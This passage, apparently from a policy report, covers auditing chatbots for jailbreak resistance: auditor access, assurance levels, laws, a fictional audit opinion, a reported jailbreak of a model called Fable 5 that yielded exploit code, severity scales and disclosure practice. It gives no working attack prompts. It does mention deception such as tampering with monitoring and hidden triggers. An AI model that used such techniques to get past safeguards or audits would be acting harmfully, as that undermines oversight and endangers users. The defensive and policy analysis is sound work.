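Finally, the auditor writes the opinion. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the file should record the developer's objections and the auditor's answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adds a rule for audits in which AI systems do much of the testing. The systems may produce hypotheses and evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must issue it.

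### What each kind of access allows

Auditors of the leading chatbots have mostly worked from outside, typing prompts and reading answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. White-box access lets an auditor examine and alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. For jailbreaks, it would also help auditors to have access to a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, which is somewhere between black-box and white-box access.

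| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Attack the chatbot as a customer would, time account closures, count false positives | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and what the model could do without it |
| Safeguards switched off | Measure the model's abilities, test each filter separately | Abilities and flaws that no prompt in the test brings out |
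| Internal records | Find tests that the developer ran but did not publish, read incident logs, trace the training data | Anything that the developer did not write down or hand over |
| Model weights | Search for attacks with the model's gradients, retrain a copy, scan for hidden triggers | How well the filters and account rules around the model work |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that no finite number of prompts can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor with the weights can also retrain a copy of the model on a few harmful examples, which can bring out knowledge that refusals had hidden, or look for evidence that a failure is unlikely. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no program can detect from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views,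 the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them, and this is stronger evidence than a hundred neutral answers would be.

They concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly. White-box access therefore gives an auditor better evidence but no guarantee.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum, and points out that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This is a strong argument for jailbreaks, because people attacking a hosted chatbot can use the product but don't have its weights. They may, however, have the weights of a similar model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on downloadable models and then tried them on the commercial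 ones.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. The public product is enough to test how long an amateur takes to find a jailbreak. Testing a claim that the model lacks an ability requires a version without safeguards, and testing a claim about repair times requires the incident log. Testing claims about hidden triggers, or about a model that anyone can download, requires the weights. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state the auditor's access and methods, because readers cannot interpret a result without knowing how the auditor obtained it.

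Developers worry that an auditor might leak the weights. The auditor can run tests through an interface that never releases them, or work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide that access. It also reports a gap between possible and existing facilities. Brundage and colleagues describe one trial in which Anthropic and AISI used software that protected both the model and the tests, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

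### How much confidence an audit buys

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Cost | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, practices that differ from the documents |
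| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

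Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all leading systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

An assurance level describes the audit, not the chatbot, so advertising a "level 2 chatbot" misuses the term. Auditors could examine a company at level 4 and conclude with great confidence that its chatbot is easy to jailbreak. The sample conclusion for level 1 is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyber attacks, which a hurried reader may well take to mean that the system can't.

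### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an audit on three scales, including the auditor's independence and the quality of the evidence. On the independence scale, self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team in the same organisation, then by a separate company that the developer hires and pays. The top grade involves a third party such as a regulator or an insurer. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so excellent evidence cannot make up for an auditor who depends on the developer.

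Most outside testers of chatbots would get the third grade at best. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but they admit that this is not enough, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between auditor and developer, and that no client provide too much of an auditor's income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%. There may not be many more than five leading AI developers to audit, and an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each.

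Another option is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. A regulator or insurer could assign the auditor, or developers could pay into a common fund. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026, before the practice of developers hiring their own auditors becomes too entrenched to change.

The developer usually also decides whether to publish the results, and may withhold poor ones. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private information, and that some do not disclose who did the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

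Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. AISI summarises a Canadian proposal under which they would publish their aims and methods as fully as possible but leave out sensitive material, including what they learned about jailbreaks. A reasonable contract would let the auditor publish the conclusion without the developer's consent and let the developer ask only for the removal of attack details.

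Researchers without a contract are worse off. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A monitoring system has difficulty distinguishing their attacks from a criminal's, and most developers' terms of use forbid both. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

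### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. The certifier checks that a company has assessed its risks, chosen measures against them, assigned people to carry them out and corrected what went wrong. The standard does not set a minimum score for a chatbot's resistance to attack.

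Suppose the phone company decides that its bot's rate of bad answers may rise by up to 30 percentage points under attack. It tests the bot and measures a rise of 28 points. Its managers discuss the result and record it in their minutes, and an engineer schedules another test for the next update. A certifier could find all this in order and issue an accurate certificate, even though the bot would still be very easy to jailbreak.

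The certificate is still useful, because a company that follows the standard should notice when an update makes its chatbot more vulnerable and should have a specific person responsible for responding. But a buyer who wants to know about jailbreaks has to ask for the test results behind the certificate.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark can be used in such a management system. They suggest that a company set a maximum Resilience Gap for each kind of harm before release, and test again whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears. They also propose seven records for the company to keep for its auditors.

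| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, random seeds, judge settings and scoring rules | Whether another team could repeat the test |
| Hardware and software versions | Whether a different result comes from different equipment |
| Log of prompts, answers, times, model versions and attack settings, with hashes | Whether anyone altered the results afterwards |
| Results for each kind of harm, with and without attacks | Where the safeguards are weak |
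| Updated risk and impact assessments | Whether the company drew conclusions from the results |
| Statement of the chosen safeguards and the reasons for them | Whether the company responded to the weaknesses it found |
| Minutes of the management review | Whether managers saw the results, and what they decided |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and editing the file changes the code. Hashes protect a test log only if someone outside the company receives them at the time of the test. Otherwise, a dishonest company could edit the log and calculate new hashes.

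The list of seven records doesn't include how well the automated judge agrees with people, which Goel and colleagues advise companies to document. An auditor should ask for this too, because the judge wrongly flagged many safe answers in the benchmark's next version. The list also omits account closures and repair times.

Goel and colleagues call their results "system-level indicators, not guarantees". They also quote a forthcoming revision of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms: "Jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely, but their occurrence and consequences can be reduced." A certificate under an ISO standard is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot cannot be jailbroken.

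### What the laws ask

No law in the following table makes a known jailbreak a breach in itself.

| Text | Duty that bears on jailbreaks | Applies from | Penalty | When a jailbreak matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable general-purpose models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer did not test for it, ignored it or failed to report serious harm |
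| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Make safeguards robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, and have outsiders evaluate the model in many cases | Published July 2025, voluntary | None of its own | If it is so easy that the safeguards were plainly too weak |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | If the framework or a public statement promised that it would not happen |
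| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | If the developer broke its framework or failed to report an incident |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state designates verification organisations | January 2027, with work for the state agency until January 2028 | None for developers that stay out | If a developer has volunteered for an assessment |
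| California AB 1405 | Auditors register, stay independent and sign their reports | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | If the auditor broke the rules on independence or reporting |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A developer that attacks its own model, finds a jailbreak, weighs the risk and takes sensible measures has met this requirement. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so developers do not have to report a jailbreak as one unless it has caused such harm.

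The code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its wording on robustness under attack comes closest to a legal standard for jailbreaks, but it sets no numerical threshold. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, and FAR.AI later found universal jailbreaks for its Grok 4.5 that took little effort. A regulator could reasonably question whether such safeguards are robust enough, but would find that much harder to argue against a developer whose chatbot withstood specialists for seven hours.

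The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not settle what "appropriate" means. According to Fortune (2026), some people think the Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors. Article 55 does not mention auditors, and a developer will probably prefer the reading that does not require them until the European Commission rejects it.

SB 53, by contrast, holds a large developer to its own published framework, so a strict promise can turn a jailbreak into a violation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the European code, requires its imaginary developer to verify, before releasing a model with certain weapons skills, that "thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". The code does not prescribe this wording. If a Californian company adopted that wording, found a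 universal jailbreak after ten hours and released the model anyway, the state would have a strong case against it.

Few companies write that way. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. They also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A company that makes fewer firm commitments has fewer to violate, so the law gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for firms of this size. It is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a single level 2 audit to cost, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

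SB 53's rules on statements may prove more useful. They forbid a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models and, if it is a large developer, about how well it follows its framework. Statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. If a company's own testers found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and a week later the company announced that its chatbot will not help build them, it would struggle to show good faith.

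New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the amended version largely follows California's model. A developer that operates in both states can probably use one framework for both, though it has to meet two sets of rules for reporting incidents.

### California's plans for auditors

California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law will have a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each will report to the agency and the legislature once a year. The California Senate press release calls the framework voluntary.

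Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed a version that would have made developers of certified models immune from civil claims for harm the models caused. A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The summary of the final law mentions neither the immunity nor the presumption.

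The legislature was right to drop immunity. A certificate covers only what the auditor tested, and the next jailbreak may be something nobody tested. Under the first version, the certificate would still have barred a person injured through such a jailbreak from suing the developer. Developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit, so there was a case for some reward, but a court can already treat an audit as evidence of care and give it the weight it deserves.

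AB 1405 sets rules for auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees for whistleblowing. An auditor with a financial or business interest that could reasonably impair independence must decline the work.

The final version weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could apply for a job as soon as the audit ends, and someone who hopes to do so may be lenient with the developer from the start.

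### Federal measures

Congress has not passed a comparable law. An executive order, such as the one of 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies. It can affect a developer through government contracts or through powers that Congress has already given those agencies, but it cannot make it an offence to sell a chatbot with a known jailbreak.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Its value to a buyer therefore depends on whether the companies let their auditors choose the tests and publish the conclusions.

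The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill from Rep. Trahan's office whose full title includes independent evaluation, would go further. It would judge a developer's measures against catastrophic risk partly by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This test resembles the comparison in a safety case and would raise the same difficulty of estimating how many people will attack the model.

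### When a safety claim has no support

Ordinary consumer-protection law applies to developers of every size. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC treats an objective product claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for the claim when making it. The agency does not have to prove that the claim was false or that anyone was harmed.

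In December 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against IntelliVision Technologies, which had advertised that photos and videos of a face could not trick its facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision settled and accepted an order that requires competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims again. A claim that no prompt will get past a chatbot's safeguards has the same form, and both claims need evidence about attackers who try hard.

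In another case, from April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and the FTC alleged that Workado had developed the detector on academic writing. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake if it tests only plain requests and then advertises resistance to attack.

Both companies settled, so no court decided how much evidence is enough. A first case often ends without a fine, although breaking the resulting order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Vague boasts such as "our most responsible assistant yet" are also hard to challenge, because they are barely claims. The law puts most pressure on companies that make definite claims, and those companies can protect themselves by testing before they make a claim and keeping the records. An audit helps only if the advertisement matches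 it. An audit opinion about biology graduates with 40 hours does not support a website's promise of safety from everyone, and small print usually does not make up for a misleading headline.

### A model opinion

The fictional Assistant 4.2 already has a claim that an auditor can test. The auditor's opinion might read as follows, with all names and numbers invented.

> Opinion on Assistant 4.2, 30 October 2026
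>
> Scope. We examined Assistant 4.2, with the safeguards of 15 October 2026, through ordinary paid accounts on the developer's website. The developer claims that fewer than one in seven people with a biology degree but no jailbreaking experience could find a technique that gets correct and usable answers to most of our sealed questions about making biological weapons, within 40 hours and 2,000 prompts. We did not examine other weapons, cyber attacks or other products that use the model.
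>
> Access. We used the public product, a version without safeguards and the developer's incident log. We did not have the model's weights or training data, and we give no opinion on hidden triggers.
>
> Tests and results. All twenty of our testers failed, which supports the claim at 95% confidence. The developer closed seven of their accounts early, and we counted these testers as failing. Three testers got usable answers to one or two questions. We repeated 200 of the developer's 1,000 filter tests, and the filters caught 189, which is consistent with the 96% that the developer reports. The filters also blocked 12 of 300 harmless biology questions. In five unannounced drills, the developer noticed our misuse three times, after between 5 and 52 hours, and missed it twice.
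>
> Remaining risk. Without safeguards, the model answers most of the sealed questions correctly. In September two professional testers needed 19 hours to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards. It no longer works, but we expect that professionals could find another.
>
> Expiry. This opinion ends on 30 April 2027. It ends sooner if the developer releases a new model version, gives the model a new tool, loosens a filter or an account rule, or trains the model on our questions. It also ends if anybody publishes a universal jailbreak that an ordinary user could follow. A repair that only blocks more requests does not end it, provided that we repeat our tests within ten days and find no loss of protection.
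>
> Independence. The developer chose us and paid $450,000 in advance, which is 6% of our yearly income. We own no shares in the developer and may publish this opinion without its consent.
>
> R. Lindqvist, lead auditor

The opinion supports the claim but is unflattering. A hospital would learn from it that the safeguards stop amateurs but may not stop professionals, and that the monitoring missed two of five drills. With only five drills, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower, but the hospital would at least know to ask about it.

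A new model version ends the opinion even if the developer expects it to be safer, since Franco found Claude Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Repairs are exempt because a developer that lost its certificate with every repair would have a reason to leave jailbreaks unfixed. Less obvious changes need judgement, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new examination. The auditor will also need new questions for the next examination, because the staff who closed the seven accounts have probably read some of the old ones.

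A PDF of the opinion would look the same in May as it did in November, even if the conditions it depends on had changed. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose live certification, in which the auditor keeps a current record of those conditions and flags or downgrades the certificate when one changes. In the simplest form, the opinion would link to a page on the auditor's website that shows whether the opinion still holds.

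## When a jailbreak is found after release

Such a page for Claude Fable 5 would have needed its first update within three days. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday the US government had restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had withdrawn it from every user.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS, reports involving researchers at Amazon and several other companies reached US officials within days of the launch. Anthropic mentions only the Amazon report.

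On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

CNAS gives two reasons for the order: the jailbreak apparently yielded information useful for cyber attacks, and Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". The two descriptions are compatible, because the government was vouching for its source and Anthropic was describing how many requests the technique worked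 on. Neither description showed how much the technique would help an attacker.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. The company also trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

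When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same flaws and reproduce the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, someone who tries the Amazon technique may get a similar answer to before. The classifier therefore adds protection only if the technique can get Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 cannot.

Much of this account comes from the company with the most at stake.

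| Point | Support |
|---|---|
| The technique got past Fable 5's safeguards | Strong, since Anthropic confirmed it after reviewing Amazon's report |
| The government restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it | Strong, since Anthropic and CNAS agree |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests, though outsiders can use most of the same models |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's own figure |
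| Fable 5's safeguards are very strong | Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agree, according to Anthropic. Timm and colleagues, working independently, found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 combinations they tried |
| The new classifier flags more harmless requests | Anthropic's own admission, without a figure |

By 30 June Anthropic was describing the jailbreak as minor, the mildest of its three categories, and as involving only routine defensive work. That description fits the search for flaws better than it fits the demonstration. In a list of allowed and blocked uses published in early July, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but developing exploits as a high-risk activity that it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block. Security staff do write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. Still, the safeguards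 seem to have let through a kind of output they were meant to block, even if other models would have produced it too.

### Anthropic's scale and the Forum's

The government and Anthropic had no common way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale along with the list. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

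In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum followed with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework covers jailbreaks of cyber safeguards and is open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Both scales use the same four questions.

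| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain, from 0 to 4. The top score is for expert-level output, or major help to experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain, from 0 to 3. The top score is for a model that attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth. Zero if it works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope, from 0 to 3. Zero for one action or target, three for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
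| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation. Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment, from 0 to 3. Zero if an expert has to steer, three if a novice can start an automated attack |
| How easily can someone get the technique? | Discoverability. Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery, from 0 to 3. Zero if it takes great expense or special access, three if anyone can look it up |

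Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, which is CJS-4, and of getting a model to produce a textbook example of a common database attack, which is CJS-0.

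If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous flaw, has no quick repair, or is worse when combined with other open findings.

The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. If a jailbroken model helps someone flood a website with traffic, but the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a zero score does not mean the jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such findings under their ordinary policies.

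The top score for capability gain means different things on Anthropic's scale and the Forum's. A jailbreak can restore everything a weak model can do and still offer nothing beyond existing tools. Such a jailbreak clearly scores zero on Anthropic's scale. On the Forum's, it seems to fit the descriptions of both zero and three, so assessors have to compare it with existing tools first.

### Scoring the Amazon report

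The following scores are an illustration. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has endorsed them, and the evidence for some is thin.

| | Evidence | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models did the same, in Anthropic's tests | 0, so the scoring stops | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | Several flaws and one demonstration | Above 0 | Perhaps 1 |
| Ease of use | Neither Anthropic nor CNAS describes how much work the attack took | Unknown | Unknown |
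| Discovery | Skilled researchers found it within three days of the launch | Low | Perhaps 1 |
| Result | | CJS-0, informational | The bottom of the scale |

The result depends on the first row, capability gain, and that score depends on what counts as the finding. If the finding is the flaws in Amazon's report, the gain is zero. If it is the technique, the gain depends on what else the technique could make Fable 5 do. Anthropic says it does not want attackers to have a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 reliably find kinds of flaw that no other model can find. Such a jailbreak would score high for capability gain, and the other three scores would then count as well.

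Someone could settle this by assembling flaws that weaker models miss and trying the technique on them. If Fable 5 still found none, the zero result would be much more convincing. Anthropic's published evidence covers only what is in Amazon's report. The government had no published scale on which to justify its order.

### How a score falls as tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it discover the flaw, and no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Making a model find the same flaw today gives no gain, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects it.

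A severity score therefore needs a date. The drop in score makes sense for a security team deciding what to repair this week, since nobody benefits from emergency work on a flaw that every scanner reports. But the lower score applies only to this flaw. A technique that unlocked the hardest discovery of 2021 might unlock the hardest discovery of 2026 in a newer model, and a developer that had rated the technique CJS-0 because Log4Shell is now well known would not expect that.

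The bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks without comparing them with other tools. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% to the quality of the answers. In its example, a technique that affects 60% of companies and 70% of models, adapts to two-thirds of subjects, and produces answers rated 80% for quality scores 6.95 out of 10.

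This score does not fall when a scanner improves, so it is a steadier measure of how badly the safeguards failed. But it can be a poor measure of danger, because a perfect jailbreak of a single model scores only 6.65, even if that model is by far the most dangerous of the ten.

### Developers scoring their own failures

Anthropic proposed its scale on the day the controls ended, and the scale's most important rule gives Anthropic's own case the lowest rating. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, and with Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the rule is not Anthropic's invention alone. But all four companies sell AI models and would prefer low ratings for jailbreaks of their own models.

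In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. They also say that a finding one company rates as top severity may barely interest another, since each uses its own rules and many keep them private. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and might gain from a larger role for outsiders, but his complaint is specific. He says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update the safeguards.

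Anthropic's rule that reviewers can only raise a score does not resolve this objection, because a developer that wants a low rating can score the capability gain as zero at the start. The discovery score creates a similar problem, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on it. A developer that binds its reporters to silence therefore gets lower severity ratings.

There are still good reasons to let the developer score the jailbreak first. It has the logs and the version of the model without safeguards, and an attack may already be under way. Outsiders can then check the score. They can repeat the comparison with other tools fairly easily, since that mostly requires the report and publicly available models.

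Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rules in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and that an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders who overruled the expert would have to sign the decision, which would appear in published statistics. If the score is used for a certificate, the auditor should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

### Getting the report to the developer

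None of this helps if the person who finds the jailbreak has no way to report it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the chatbot had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the developers of leading models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google relies on buttons and forms inside its products, which don't let users describe a technique and don't guarantee a response. Google argues that a disclosure programme does not suit such problems because fixing them takes long-term work.

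OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's NDA bars them from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. She was criticising NDAs in bounties, not judging the Fable 5 case.

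Some secrecy is necessary, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. But an NDA without an end date stops a researcher from warning a government, and possibly another company whose model has the same weakness. The older practice in software security was an embargo of a few months, during which the researcher could still tell affected parties privately. Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards.

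Publishing a flaw's details after it is fixed works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A correct software patch usually removes the flaw, so publishing the details afterwards does limited harm. A chatbot's developer may have blocked one form of a technique while similar forms still work, and publishing the details would show attackers where to look. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed NDA largely deals with this problem. It would require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let them describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

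Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks comes close to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report the same technique to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure after the suspension, which would explain why biology still has the stricter rules.

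Fear of lawsuits may also keep developers from responding to jailbreak reports, since a record that a company knew about a jailbreak could help an injured person prove negligence. Protected disclosure therefore has to cover researchers who break the terms of use in good faith, and it would work better if courts treated fixing a jailbreak quickly as evidence of care.

### From a report to a repair

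Suppose a customer tells a phone company that an unusual phrasing makes its bot quote a rival's price. The company first has to reproduce the failure, using an ordinary account and the safeguards running at the time. Twenty or so attempts would show whether the phrasing works nearly always or only now and then. The company should also check whether the quoted price is correct and search its logs for other customers who used the same phrasing.

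CNAS also wants the government to reproduce serious jailbreaks and their variants, and to try them on other companies' models. In the Fable 5 case, the order came before the joint review of the evidence, and nobody could use the model during the review. Officials may have had information they could not publish. But if Anthropic was right that officials had only verbal evidence, they could have learned a great deal from a day or two of testing.

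After rating the finding, the developer has to contain the problem until it can fix it properly. For the weekend, the phone company might stop its bot from discussing any prices. CNAS lists stronger measures for more dangerous models, including limiting access to users with a verified identity and, in the most extreme case, shutting the model down completely. It also suggests helping the likely victims, for instance by protecting computer systems that the jailbroken model could help attack.

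In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using against power grids, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately after it confirms the severity. It also promises to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Auditors should measure repair times from when the report arrives, because a developer could otherwise take a week to confirm the severity and still record a response within the hour.

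A repair needs at least three kinds of test. First, the developer repeats the reported technique. About 300 attempts without a success would support a claim that it now fails more than 99% of the time. Second, the developer tries related prompts, preferably written by people who have not seen the examples used to train the repair. These prompts should cover other wordings and languages, long conversations and tasks with many steps. CNAS measures success on such tasks separately, as the "depth" of a jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works for a single answer may fail over a long task. Third, the developer reruns its harmless requests to check that the repair doesn't block them too, since the easiest repair is to block everything that resembles the technique.

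### Who else has to know

A technique that works on one chatbot may work on others. A March 2025 agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, lets the Forum's member companies share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have shared whole collections of jailbreaks. This is the companies' own account, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish how much they use the arrangement.

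Anthropic has committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and sharing the new safeguards, so that officials can test them independently. The auditor and the businesses that built products on the model also need to be told which uses are affected and since when, though they don't need the jailbreak prompt.

There are two main proposals for who should coordinate the response to a jailbreak. CNAS favours a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would receive reports, reproduce and rate the jailbreaks, inform the rest of the government and approve public disclosure. The rating would depend on how many subjects a jailbreak covers, how long a task it works for, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can obtain it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give much of this work to an independent clearinghouse. It would notify governments and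 all affected developers at the same time, pay researchers from a fund that developers finance, and publish how often each model fails and how long repairs take.

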